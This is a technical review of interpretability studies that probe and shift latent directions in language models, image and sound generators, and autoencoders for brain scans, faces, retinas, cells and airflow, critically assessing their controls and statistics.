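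The weak result for latitude is probably due more to the model's difficulty comparing latitudes than to the direction. With the best of ten wordings, the model answered 76 per cent of comparisons of birth years correctly but only 56 per cent of comparisons of latitudes, where guessing would give 50 per cent. If the model either works out an answer or guesses, about two-thirds of its correct answers on birth years come from a real comparison, but only about a fifth of those on latitudes do. A shift along the right direction cannot change a comparison that the model is not making. The probe therefore does well on latitude, but the model hardly uses this property for the task.

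A changed answer is also weaker evidence than a changed year, because there are only two possible answers. A direction that made the model say yes more often, whatever the question, would also change many answers. Asking the reverse question, whether the first person was born after the second, would test for this, since the same shift should then push the answer towards no if the direction encodes birth year. El-Shangiti and colleagues also acknowledge that success depends heavily on the step size α, whose influence they did not fully explore.

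### Which object is in the box

The features in these tests are facts the model learned in training, but Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, studied a feature that exists only within the prompt. Their prompt listed seven boxes with one object in each, starting with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and ended with "Box Z contains the". To complete the sentence, a model has to connect Box Z with coffee.

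In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the first principal component of the vectors at the box names in the final sentence put the boxes in the order the text mentioned them. Moving the vector for Box Z one step along this component changed the model's answer from "coffee" to "stone", and moving it two steps changed the answer to "map". Across 1,000 lists, the most common answer after three steps was the object three places later in the list. Some shifts repeated or skipped an object, because each place in the order covers a range of positions along the component.

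Dai and colleagues also fitted PLS to predict a box's place in the order. The first PLS component and the first principal component each had a regression score close to 1. Such agreement is expected when a feature accounts for most of the variance. The names and objects varied at random, so order was the main systematic difference between the vectors. Principal components did much worse than PLS for year of birth, which is only one of many differences between well-known people.

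A box's order in the list is strongly correlated with its position in the text, since later boxes come after more words. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues put filler phrases of different lengths in front of the list, which moved every box later in the text without changing the order. The component's values still had a high rank correlation with the order but almost none with the length of the filler. The researchers found similar directions in Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models, though only on artificial lists.

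### Year of birth or start of career

In *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025), Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues investigated whether side effects arise because a probe for one property partly measures another. They trained PLS probes on Heinzerling and Inui's data, then tested them on 402 people with known years of birth, death and starting work, and on 777 places with five known properties. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen2.5 3B and 32B.

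Year of birth and year of starting work are hard to separate, because their rank correlation is 0.98 across 8,094 people in Wikidata. Takagi and colleagues therefore used partial correlations, which measure how closely a prediction ŷ follows one property s when another property t is held fixed:

r(ŷ, s | t) = (r(ŷ, s) − r(ŷ, t) r(s, t)) / √((1 − r(ŷ, t)²)(1 − r(s, t)²))

They call the result fidelity when s is the property the probe was trained on and t is the other one. To measure contamination, they apply the same probe to questions about the other property and measure how well it predicts that property when the one it was trained on is held fixed. The table gives approximate results for Llama 3.1 8B.

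| Probe trained on | Other property | Fidelity | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | Year of starting work | above 0.3 | below 0.2 |
| Year of starting work | Year of birth | below 0.2 | above 0.4 |
| Population | Area | above 0.7 | below 0.3 |
| Area | Population | below 0.6 | above 0.4 |

The probe for starting work mostly tracked year of birth. On questions about year of birth, it even predicted the answer better than the probe trained on year of birth did. Takagi and colleagues suggest that facts more common in the training text dominate related ones. If so, a researcher who shifted a vector along the direction for starting work would probably change the year of birth as well, and could not detect this from a high R-squared.

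The exact figures for years should be read with caution, because when two properties are almost identical, partial correlations are very sensitive to small changes in the ordinary correlations. Suppose a probe's predictions have a correlation of 0.90 with both year of birth and year of starting work. The partial correlation is then 0.21 for each. If the correlation with year of starting work is 0.88 instead, the partial correlation rises to 0.40 for year of birth and falls to −0.02 for year of starting work. A difference of 0.02 in an ordinary correlation can therefore make one property appear dominant. Population and area have a correlation of only 0.57, so the result for that pair is more reliable.

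The contamination score could also arise because Takagi and colleagues took the vectors at the end of the question, after the model had processed which property to give. A probe that detected only the size of the coming answer would correlate with whichever property the question was about. Giving the model only a name, without a question, reduces this problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, doing so lowered the average strength of correlation across different properties only from 0.25 to 0.21, so the wording of the question explains little of the average overlap. But that average includes many pairs of unrelated properties, so the result may not hold for the pairs in the table.

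In a second experiment, Takagi and colleagues used the prompt to change the vectors. Before asking for the area of Sapporo, for example, they listed the areas of other cities, which were irrelevant to the question. With the true answer held fixed, the models' answers tended to rise with the average of the listed numbers. The effect grew with the number of examples and was stronger in the smaller models. With eight examples, the value that a PLS probe read from the vector at the final question mark also tended to rise with that average.

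The probe's reading correlated less strongly with the model's answer than with the listed numbers, and the gap was wider in the larger models. The irrelevant numbers seem to change the vectors in all the models, but larger models appear to rely less on the part that the probe can read. This evidence is only correlational because the researchers did not shift the vectors directly. They also did not find a single set of directions that represents size for every property, which a fully shared number scale would require.

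### Correct and incorrect answers

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied PLS to a yes-or-no feature, whether an answer is correct. Their main dataset, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. They tested 11 models, giving each answer to the model and taking the vector at the answer's last token. Whenever they split the data, they kept both answers to a question in the same half.

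They compared PLS with two other ways of finding a direction. Linear discriminant analysis finds the direction that best separates the two classes relative to the spread within them, while the difference of means does not account for that spread. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Discriminant analysis | Difference of means, raw | Difference of means, standardised | PLS, one component | PLS, five components |
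|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.549 | 0.469 | 0.719 | 0.719 | 0.766 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.613 | 0.729 | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.786 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.842 | 0.904 | 0.910 | 0.910 | 0.949 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.840 | 0.833 | 0.842 | 0.842 | 0.916 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.805 | 0.857 | 0.871 | 0.871 | 0.924 |

The standardised difference of means and one-component PLS score the same in all five models and in the four others for which Cho and colleagues report both. They should agree, because for a yes-or-no feature the first PLS weight vector is the difference of means. Any advantage of PLS over the standardised difference of means therefore comes from the later components. In GPT-2, the raw difference of means was no better than chance, because a few latent numbers with very large values dominated it.

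A likely reason for the poor results of discriminant analysis is that it has to estimate how thousands of latent numbers vary together from about 1,300 training examples, which makes its weights unstable in the same way as those of least squares. Cho and colleagues attribute the results partly to its being limited to one direction. That is unlikely to be the reason, because a penalised logistic regression also uses a single direction and reached 0.943 in Llama 3.2 3B and 0.916 in Qwen2 7B, about as high as PLS.

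In every model, the AUC peaked with two to eight components and then fell. In GPT-2, it dropped from 0.758 with three components to 0.621 with 32. Cho and colleagues conclude that correctness occupies only two to eight dimensions. But the best number of components also depends on the number of examples, so the peak is better evidence of how many components to use with this dataset than of how many dimensions the model uses.

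They also shifted the models' vectors while the models wrote their own answers. They fitted a direction on 200 questions and tested it on the other 617, counting an answer as correct if it shared more words with the correct reference answers than with the incorrect ones. In Qwen2 7B, where the direction came from logistic regression, the error rate fell from 0.61 at one end of the range of shifts to 0.52 at the other, compared with 0.56 without a shift. In the other five models, the direction came from PLS. The table shows how many percentage points the error rate fell across the range; negative values mean it rose.

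| Model | Fitted direction | Random direction | Direction perpendicular to the fitted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The fitted direction reduced errors in all six models, but the evidence is stronger for some models than for others. With 617 questions, the standard error of the difference between two independent error rates is about 2.8 points. The reductions of nine or ten points are well above that, while the reduction in Gemma 2 2B is no larger than the standard error and smaller than the changes from both control directions. Even the strongest shift left Qwen2 7B wrong on more than half of the questions, although the probe separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUC above 0.9.

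Cho and colleagues consider distributed alignment search their strongest evidence for a small number of dimensions. This method learns a few directions such that swapping two vectors' positions along them swaps the result. In this study, the result was the output of a classifier trained on stored vectors. The experiment didn't run the language model's later layers, so it shows how many directions the classifier depends on, not how many the model uses. Similarly, their finding that deleting the fitted direction reduces a probe's AUC to chance shows that the probe depends on that direction, not that the model uses it.

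The direction also depended heavily on the dataset. Probes trained on TruthfulQA had an average AUC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other sets of questions. On a fourth set, HaluEval, they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, although a probe trained on HaluEval reached about 0.98. The TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.08. This suggests that much of what a probe learns from one dataset is specific to how that dataset's wrong answers were produced. Training on several datasets at once raised the average AUC on unseen datasets to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models.

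Judging supplied answers is also easier than judging the model's own. On multiple-choice questions, a detector for Qwen2 7B had an AUC of 0.957 on supplied answers and 0.688 on answers the model chose itself. Cho and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations for the high scores. Answer length alone gave an AUC of only 0.54, and a probe trained on the original answers reached 0.926 on rephrased answers to new questions. They also warn against assigning a meaning to any single PLS component.

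### Results on newer models

Heinzerling and Inui's models date from 2023, and the newest models in the studies of comparisons, binding, confounding and correctness date from 2024, so the support from later models is only indirect. *Pretty Linear Liars*, from November 2026, went back to Llama 2 7B to test birth years.

The closest evidence comes from Qwen3, a family of models released in 2025. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* compared shifts along fitted concept directions with shifts of the same length along random ones. On its measure of control over the output, the fitted directions scored 0.47 in Qwen3 8B and 0.35 in Qwen3 14B, while the random directions scored 0.001 and 0.014. Linear directions can therefore still control the output of these models, at least for broad categories of words. The study did not use PLS or test numeric properties.

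*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) examined how OLMo 2 7B, a model from late 2024, chooses the tense of a verb after a phrase such as "In 1950, there". It used distributed alignment search on the running model and found a small set of directions that carries the year's influence on the tense. Swapping in vectors from phrases without a year, such as "In summary there", did not work. Because distributed alignment search looks for directions that change the output, it is more likely than PLS to find directions that act through normally inactive pathways.

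Other ordered features may not lie along a straight line. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar studied bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B. Features a model can work out from the current word fragment lay along a one-dimensional curve. Features that require combining information from several positions or extracting meaning had representations with more dimensions or no coherent structure. For these, a straight shift along a single PLS component is unlikely to move the feature through its values in order.

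## Tests on images and engineering data

Of eight studies of brain scans, faces, air flow, sound and image generators, five only predict features from a network's internal vectors, without decoding anything. The other three also change the vectors and decode the result. Decoded faces, brain scans and air flow are harder to measure than a language model's answers.

### Brain scans

In *Latent Representation Learning from 3D Brain MRI for Latent Analysis and Prediction*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained VAEs on brain scans of 6,503 healthy people and 916 people with multiple sclerosis. The encoder condensed each scan to 512 numbers. They kept all scans of a patient in the same set, fitted PLS on the training and validation scans, and then computed component scores for the separate test scans, so the figures for the first PLS component come from held-out scans.

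| Feature | Measure | Healthy people | People with multiple sclerosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| White matter volume | Correlation | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Grey matter volume | Correlation | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Sex | AUC | 0.86 | 0.91 |

The first two principal components had little visible relation to either volume and separated the sexes barely better than chance. So volume and sex lie mostly outside the two directions in which the latent vectors vary most. Later principal components may well contain them, but the comparison included only the first two.

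With a correlation of 0.83, a straight-line prediction from the first component could explain at most 69 per cent of the variance in white matter volume. In the patients, the limit is 40 per cent. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the disease changes the brain in complex ways that are harder to capture. The correlation may also be lower in the patients because their ages vary less, which probably narrows the range of brain volumes, and because PLS was fitted to only 2,170 of their scans, compared with 5,852 scans of healthy people.

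The study has no control with shuffled labels or an untrained network. The shuffled-label control is less urgent because the scores come from held-out data, but correlated features remain a problem. Men have larger brains on average, so a component that separates the sexes will also correlate with brain volume. Computing the correlation separately for men and women would show how much of it remains within each sex.

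Trinh and colleagues stretched each brain scan to fit a common template, which removes much of the difference in overall size, and estimated the volumes with a separate program, SynthSeg. If SynthSeg measured the scans before the stretching, the encoder never received the brains' original sizes, and the probe would have had to predict the volumes from related features such as sex or the brain's shape.

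The choice of training loss also affected what could be read from the latent vectors. The second term of the VAE loss, averaged over all scans, splits into two parts:

E[KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))] = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The first part is the mutual information between scan and latent vector, so an ordinary VAE is penalised for storing information about its input. Trinh and colleagues removed this part and kept a penalty on the overall distribution of latent vectors. On healthy test scans, the R-squared for age was 0.48 with their model and 0.20 with an ordinary VAE. A plain autoencoder, which has neither penalty, reached 0.42, so most of the gain came from no longer penalising stored information.

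The absolute level of these scores is uncertain because the paper reports two different figures for the spread of ages. In the results, guessing the mean age gives a typical error of 12.0 years, but the data summary lists a standard deviation of 21.4 years. With the larger figure, the same prediction errors would give the model an R-squared of 0.84.

Trinh and colleagues' results support the claim that brain volume can be read from the latent vectors. The model has a decoder, but they leave changing the vectors to future work, so they did not test whether moving a vector along the PLS direction would make the decoder draw a larger volume of white matter.

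In *Latent Space Projections and Atlases, a Cautionary Tale in Deep Neuroimaging*, Gorriz, Segovia and colleagues (2026) also applied PLS to an autoencoder for brain scans, but fitted and evaluated it on the same people. They used grey-matter images of 818 people who were healthy or had mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. They reduced the latent vectors to three components by several methods and paired each component with the average grey matter in each of 116 brain regions. They counted a region as significant if a classifier for the diagnosis had an error below 50 per cent after they added a margin for overfitting.

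In the comparison between healthy people and those with mild impairment, principal components gave no significant regions, and t-SNE, a nonlinear method, never gave more than 11. With PLS, all 116 regions were significant for every component, layer and pair of groups. Gorriz and colleagues attribute the PLS result to overfitting, because PLS used the diagnoses to construct its components.

The size of the latent vectors makes this explanation very plausible. The innermost layer has 311,296 numbers (64 × 16 × 19 × 16), and the comparison with mild impairment involves 481 people. If the numbers were independent and had equal variance, a single PLS component would fit even shuffled diagnoses with an R-squared above 0.99 on the training data. The safety margin allows for the flexibility of the final classifier, but apparently not for fitting PLS beforehand.

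How they counted regions probably added to the problem. Each test used a component together with a region, so a component that separates the groups by itself can pass with every region. This would explain why principal components, too, often gave all 116 regions or none. The map of "significant" regions is therefore weak evidence of where the groups differ. A more direct test would be to decode vectors shifted along the component and measure grey matter in each region, but the study uses the latent vectors without decoding them.

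### Impressions of faces

Some features exist only in observers' judgements, so human raters must supply the labels. For *Deep models of superficial face judgments* (2022), Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues collected 1,020,000 ratings of about 1,000 artificial faces. At least 30 people rated each face on each of 34 attributes, including age, hair colour and trustworthiness. The trustworthiness ratings reflect the raters' impressions and stereotypes, not anyone's character. A GAN generated the faces, so their 512-number latent vectors were known exactly and errors from GAN inversion could not affect the probe.

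Ridge regression predicted most attributes with a cross-validated R-squared between 0.5 and almost 0.8. Accuracy rose with the number of raters per face for nearly all attributes, as expected when disagreement between raters adds noise to the labels. As few as ten principal components of the latent vectors seemed enough to explain most of the predictable variance. These impressions, unlike brain volume in the scans, depend largely on directions in which the latent vectors vary a lot.

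Peterson and colleagues estimated the highest possible score by repeatedly splitting the raters in half, correlating the two sets of average ratings, and squaring the result. This estimate is too low, because the reliability of each half's averages is the correlation itself, not its square, and averages over all the raters are more reliable still. If the halves have a correlation of 0.5, the estimate is 0.25, but the highest possible score is actually 0.67.

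This weakens one of Peterson and colleagues' conclusions. Ratings of how familiar a face looks were hard to predict, but the predictions came close to the estimated ceiling, so they inferred that the model was not the cause of the poor predictions. A corrected ceiling might show that the probe misses much of what raters agree on.

For the traversal, they added multiples of an attribute's ridge weights to a face's latent vector and decoded the result. They describe the changes as smooth and effective, but changing one impression probably changes others too, because the impressions overlap so much. Ratings of happy and outgoing correlated at 0.93, and ratings of dominant and trustworthy at −0.81. With correlations this high, the adjustment that Balakrishnan and colleagues used would leave little of the original direction. Finding out which impression changed most would require rating the shifted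 faces on several attributes.

*Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder* (López and Triesch, 2026) tests whether separately trained networks represent an impression such as attractiveness in the same way. López and Triesch trained 12 VAEs, three on each of four collections of faces, without attractiveness labels. They then encoded 597 photographs that people had rated for attractiveness. To control for differences between groups, they standardised the ratings within each of eight combinations of ethnicity and gender.

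The latent numbers of two networks are not directly comparable, because each training run can arrive at a differently rotated latent space. López and Triesch therefore looked for a rotation (possibly with a reflection) Q_m for each network m that brings its table of latent vectors Z_m as close as possible to a common template M:

minimise Σ ‖Z_m Q_m − M‖²

After this alignment, they fitted an attractiveness direction in each latent space. The average cosine similarity between two networks' directions was 0.833, far above the value of about 0.09 typical of two random directions in 128 dimensions. But the similarity was still 0.632 when they shuffled the ratings within each group and gave every network the same shuffled ratings.

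Shuffled ratings can give similar directions across networks because all the networks encode the same faces. If the faces with high shuffled ratings happen to have wide jaws, for example, the fitted direction will point towards wide jaws in every network. Much of the agreement therefore shows that the networks arrange faces similarly, regardless of the label. Only the rise from 0.632 to 0.833 depends on the real ratings.

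A second test predicted attractiveness ratings for faces excluded from both the alignment and the fitting. The correlation was 0.534 for a direction from the same network and 0.516 for one from a network trained on a different collection. The direction thus transfers with little loss, although it explains less than 30 per cent of the variance in the ratings.

Transfer does not show that the direction is specific to attractiveness, because any linearly readable feature should transfer between aligned latent spaces that contain similar information. Trustworthiness ratings of the same photographs correlate with attractiveness at 0.559, so the direction may partly reflect trustworthiness. López and Triesch describe their results as correlational and did not decode faces shifted along the direction.

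### Air flow around wings

Engineering data have an advantage over faces because a simulation gives exact values for most features and physics provides an independent check on the output. Tognaccini, Saetta and Iaccarino (2026), in *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with only one to three latent numbers on airflow around wing sections. They use "PLS" to mean "physical latent space", a set of coordinates derived from known physics, rather than partial least squares. They use ridge regression and report cross-validated R-squared values.

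| Data | Latent numbers | Angle of the wing | Shape of the wing | Lift | Drag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin wings, linear theory | 2 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 (camber) | not tested | not tested |
| One thick wing, exact theory without friction | 2 | 0.997–0.999 | fixed | 0.999–1.000 | not tested |
| Four wings, turbulent flow | 2 | 0.88–0.94 | 0.13–0.29 (thickness) | 0.77–0.84 | 0.86–0.90 |
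| Four other wings, with and without friction | 3 | 0.94 | 0.83 (thickness) | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The ranges in the first three rows cover four training runs. As with the face networks, the latent numbers differed from run to run, but the same features remained linearly readable.

The autoencoder kept some information about thickness despite the low scores. When Tognaccini and colleagues plotted the two latent numbers against each other, they could still recognise the effect of thickness on the angle at which a wing stalls. A linear probe misses much of this information because the relationship is curved. Thickness also changes the flow much less than the wing's angle does, so a network with two latent numbers gains little from giving thickness a separate direction. The higher score in the last row may come from the third latent number, but that dataset also has thicker wings and a smaller range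 of angles.

The score for drag also needs careful interpretation, because drag rises with the angle of the wing. Tognaccini and colleagues acknowledge that the latent numbers may predict drag partly because they encode the angle. Comparing wings at the same angle would show whether the latent numbers predict drag apart from the angle.

A regression on two or three latent numbers can't easily overfit 124 or 272 simulations, so a control with shuffled labels matters less here than with 512 numbers. Tognaccini and colleagues list comparisons with null models as future work. The use of ordinary cross-validation is a more serious weakness, because the simulations are one degree apart and each test case has close neighbours in the training data. Holding out a whole wing would show whether the regression also works for new shapes.

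They also changed a latent vector in the network with three latent numbers and measured the output. They first trained two of the numbers on simulations without friction, then added simulations with friction and let the third, V₃, account for the difference. Setting V₃ to zero should therefore remove the effect of friction from the decoded flow. They tried this for one wing at a ten-degree angle and compared the change in surface pressure with a calculation by Xfoil, a separate airflow program. The two curves agree well in the plot.

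This is a better test than looking at pictures, because Xfoil was not used in training. But it covers only one case, and both versions of it, with and without friction, belong to the set of simulations used to build the model. The training scheme had also assigned V₃ its role, so the result confirms that the decoder uses V₃ as intended, but it is not evidence that an autoencoder would separate friction without such guidance.

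At an angle of zero, the size of V₃ followed a power law in the Reynolds number, which measures how weak friction is relative to the flow's momentum:

|V₃| = 8.04 · Re^(−0.2545)

The fit has an R-squared of 0.997, but the data contain only three finite Reynolds numbers, and many smooth curves can pass close to three values. Tognaccini and colleagues caution that the exponent depends on the scale the network happened to learn. V₃ falls steadily as the Reynolds number rises in all four wings, and this result is firmer than the fitted exponent.

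### Choosing the layer in image and sound generators

Researchers can attach a probe at several points in a text-to-image generator. Stable Diffusion first converts the prompt into vectors with CLIP, a separately trained text encoder. A second network then removes noise from a latent image in 50 steps, guided by those vectors, and a VAE decoder turns the finished latent image into a picture.

Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025), in *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*, fitted ridge regressions at all these stages before the final decoder. Their prompts were 1,000 nouns, such as "bear", that people had rated from 1 to 5 on 229 attributes, such as whether the object is dangerous. They generated 50 latent images per noun and put all 50 in the same cross-validation fold. In the permutation test, 99.74 per cent of the probes on the finished latent images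 did better than chance.

The prediction error was lowest at the last layer of CLIP, before the network began generating an image. In the latent image, the error rose over the early steps and then levelled off. Braunstein and colleagues conclude that CLIP supplies the meaning and that the rest of the system mainly renders it as an image. Someone who had probed only the finished latent image would have found that it predicted the attributes, and might have concluded that the image-generating network had computed them.

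But a higher error in the latent image does not show that information disappeared. The ratings describe bears in general, whereas each image shows one bear in one pose. The legs also appear in different places from image to image, and a linear probe gives each place its own fixed weight. A person could still see in the decoded picture that the animal has legs.

Braunstein and colleagues also report that attributes of appearance and shape were harder to predict than others, which is surprising for an image generator. But they compared typical errors in rating points rather than R-squared, which can mislead when attributes differ in how much their ratings vary. An attribute that is almost always rated 1 has a small error even if the probe guesses the same value every time. This problem doesn't arise when the same set of attributes is compared across layers. The study also did not shift any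 vectors. Testing whether the image-making network uses a CLIP direction for danger would require shifting vectors along that direction and asking people to rate the resulting pictures.

McCallum and Grierson (2026), in *Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders*, found that the best layer depended on how they measured encoding. They studied the decoder of RAVE, a VAE that generates music, trained separately on strings, drums and vocals. For pitch and two measures of timbre, the individual units that tracked a feature most closely were concentrated in the late layers, but nonlinear probes that combined many units predicted best from the middle layers.

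The results also depended on the test sounds. The average strength of the rank correlation between a unit's activity and the feature was 0.45 for artificial tones that differed only in pitch and 0.76 for artificial pulses that differed only in tempo. For real recordings, the average over all features was 0.25, well above the roughly 0.09 obtained with shuffled labels. When only one property varies, almost any unit that responds to the sound will vary with that property. On real recordings, nonlinear probes had an average R-squared of 0.56, about 0.15 higher than linear probes, so the linear probes missed some of the information. McCallum and Grierson analysed the decoder's activity without changing it, so they did not test whether changing these units' activity would alter the pitch or tempo of the sound.

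### Predicting and changing colour

Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026) ran the most complete of these tests, on colour, in *The Latent Color Subspace*. They studied FLUX.1, an image generator that, like Stable Diffusion, refines a latent image in steps. The latent image is a grid of patches, each with its own vector. They encoded 400 pictures, each a single solid colour, averaged the patch vectors within each picture, and found that three principal components accounted for all the variance.

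A solid colour has only three degrees of freedom, but the vectors could still have lain on a curved surface that extends into many more dimensions, so finding them in a flat three-dimensional space is informative. *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a similar result for 300 solid colours, with three components accounting for over 99 per cent of the variance. This is less striking because that model represents each patch with only four numbers.

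In FLUX.1, the colours form a double cone. Black and white are the two tips, and the hues form a circle around the middle. Pach and colleagues located black, white and six hues by encoding solid colours, and used these eight points to read off any other colour. If b and w are the positions of black and white, the lightness of a point c is

l = (c − b)·(w − b) / ‖w − b‖²

Hue is the angle around the line from black to white, and saturation is the distance from that line divided by the largest distance possible at that lightness and hue. Reading hue as an angle avoids the problem linear probes have with circular features.

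During generation, the patches start near mid-grey and spread out towards their final colours. Pach and colleagues measured the average shift and spread at each step on 26 pictures of coloured walls, and corrected for both before reading the colour. After ten of the 50 steps, the reading differed from the average colour of the finished wall by 9 units on a standard scale of perceived colour difference, compared with 23 for decoding the unfinished latent image. However, these were the same 26 pictures used to calculate the correction, and on new pictures of objects both methods gave a difference of 13.

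To change a colour, they moved the patches within the three-dimensional space. Early in generation, a straight shift works best, because the average patch is still close to grey and rotating it around the grey line has almost no effect. Late in generation, a straight shift damages texture, and rotating the patches to change their hue works better. They combined the two movements at step 9. The table compares the results with those from naming the colour in the prompt. Structural similarity compares grey versions of the picture before and after the change, and 1 means they are identical.

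| How they set the colour | Correct colour on a standard test | Average colour difference from the target | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 9% | 42 | not applicable |
| Named it in the prompt | 79% | 23 | 0.46 |
| Shifted the whole latent image | 72% | 16 | 0.56 |
| Shifted only the object's patches | 68% | 14 | 0.59 |

The prompt did better at producing the right basic colour, while the shifts came closer to an exact shade and changed the rest of the picture less. But a structural similarity below 0.6 still indicates substantial change. An intervention at step 9 leaves 41 steps in which the new colour can alter what the generator draws. Some of these changes are desirable, such as a matching reflection on a table.

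Control was also uneven across hue, saturation and lightness. When Pach and colleagues shifted only the object's patches, the average error was 14 degrees for hue and 6 percentage points for lightness, but 37 points for saturation, compared with 59 points without any intervention. They did not report a comparison with random shifts of the same size, which would help to show how much of the structural change comes from disturbing the latent image at all. However, a random shift could hardly produce a requested colour 72 per cent of the time.

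## How decoded pictures can mislead

Colour is easy to recognise in a decoded picture, but the changes along most latent directions are harder to describe. What a viewer sees in them may come from the decoder or from the viewer's expectations.

### Traversals that nobody can name

Julian, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-omic analysis of deep learning-derived phenotypes*, condensed photographs and cross-sectional scans of the retina into 256 numbers each and looked for links between these numbers and diseases of the heart and brain. To interpret a latent number, they took an image for which it was near average, moved it four standard deviations each way, decoded the results and mapped the differences. Two ophthalmologists from the research team reviewed the maps independently. Many traversals showed only diffuse changes in brightness that were hard to interpret, and the study presents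 only the traversals that were readable.

These shifts also exceed the common limit of three standard deviations. If a latent number is normally distributed, only about four of the 63,946 training photographs lie more than four standard deviations from its average.

Leaving out the unreadable cases makes a latent space look easier to interpret than it is. A reader who sees 20 clear strips cannot tell whether the researchers examined 20 latent numbers or 256. The unreadable numbers may also matter as much as the others. In the retinal scans, number 215 correlated significantly with 239 neurological traits, compared with 222 for number 209 and 255 for number 218. Yet Julian and colleagues could not clearly link number 215 to any part of the retina.

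A traversal that is easy to interpret can also make a chance association look convincing. Julian and colleagues corrected for the number of tests within each latent number, but not for the number of latent numbers, because they thought a stricter correction would miss too many real associations. At an error rate of 5 per cent for each latent number, up to about 13 of the 256 could show a false association in a single analysis. If moving one of these visibly changes the blood vessels, its traversal will seem to explain the false association.

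Jan, Evarts and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous patterning behavior emerges from human stem cell-based embryo model*, had only 16 latent numbers to examine. They filmed gastruloids, colonies of stem cells that imitate an early stage of embryonic development, using a fluorescent marker for the protein SOX2. For each latent number, they lined up seven real images in order of its value, but they could not readily interpret most of the 16. Number 1 seemed to follow the colony's horizontal position in the picture, and number 6 seemed to follow the size of the bright central region.

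Real images differ in many ways at once, so Jan and colleagues also shifted number 6 alone and decoded the result. The changes were too faint to see directly, but a heat map showed that they were mainly in the centre. Less expectedly, it also showed the colony's edge becoming brighter at the bottom left and darker elsewhere.

They take the result for number 6 as a sign that the other latent numbers may also capture something biologically meaningful. That is weak evidence, because they chose number 6 for being readable. A useful control would be to mix in strips whose images are in random order, without telling the viewers which ones are shuffled. If viewers find a nameable trend in one shuffled strip out of ten, chance alone would produce about one or two readable latent numbers out of 16.

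Researchers can avoid most of this bias by choosing strips with a rule that ignores readability. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* shows traversals for six of ten latent numbers, chosen because the output is most sensitive to them. Researchers can also report how many strips they examined and how many they could name.

### One latent number with several names

Even a clear strip of decoded pictures may fit more than one feature name. In *A deep generative model of 3D single-cell organization*, Donovan-Maiye, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained VAEs on more than 40,000 three-dimensional images of human stem cells. They labelled each traversal with the measured cell feature that correlated most strongly with the latent number, such as cell volume for latent number 188 and nuclear surface area for number 465. They warn that the cell features are highly correlated, so one latent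 number may correlate with many of them.

A traversal does little to show whether a latent direction encodes a cell's surface area or its volume. If a cell grows by 10 per cent in every direction, its surface area rises by 21 per cent and its volume by 33 per cent, so a strip of pictures of growing cells is consistent with either name. To distinguish the two, a researcher needs cells that differ in one feature but not the other, such as round and flat cells of equal volume.

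An accurate name can also leave the cause unknown. Latent 71 followed the total brightness of the dye that marks DNA. Donovan-Maiye and colleagues give three possible reasons for differences in brightness: uneven dyeing, the doubling of DNA before a cell divides, and the condensing of chromosomes during division. The first is a laboratory artefact and the other two are biological, but any of them could make the decoded nucleus brighter.

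### Details that the decoder supplies

A latent vector rarely specifies a whole picture, so the decoder has to fill in the rest. *Latent Diffusion Autoencoders* first trained a diffusion model to generate brain scans without a latent vector, then froze it and trained an encoder and an added decoder branch to supply information the frozen model lacked. Such a system can draw a plausible brain whatever the vector contains, so a realistic picture is no evidence that its details come from the vector.

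To see which details came from the latent vector and which from the noise, the researchers held the latent vector fixed and drew new noise, as Preechakul and colleagues had done with faces. They did this three times each for a healthy person and a patient with Alzheimer's disease. The overall shape of the brain and the patient's enlarged ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain) stayed the same, while finer details varied. Across the test scans, structural similarity to the original was about 0.87 with random noise and 0.96 with the noise map computed from the scan itself.

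The researchers judged the ventricles by eye in two people. A stronger version of the test would measure a feature f in many decoded scans, with several noise maps for each latent vector z, and compute

share fixed by the vector = 1 − E[var(f | z)] / var(f)

The share of a feature's variance that the vector fixes is 1 minus a ratio, which is the average variance between scans that share a vector divided by the variance across all the scans. If the volume of the hippocampus has a standard deviation of 0.5 millilitres overall and 0.1 between noise draws, the vector fixes 1 − 0.01/0.25, or 96 per cent, of the variance. If the depth of a particular fold has a standard deviation of 0.40 millimetres overall and 0.38 between noise draws, the vector fixes only 10 per cent, and a viewer should not draw conclusions from that fold.

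A detail that changes along a traversal with one noise map may not change with another, so researchers should repeat the traversal with several noise maps.

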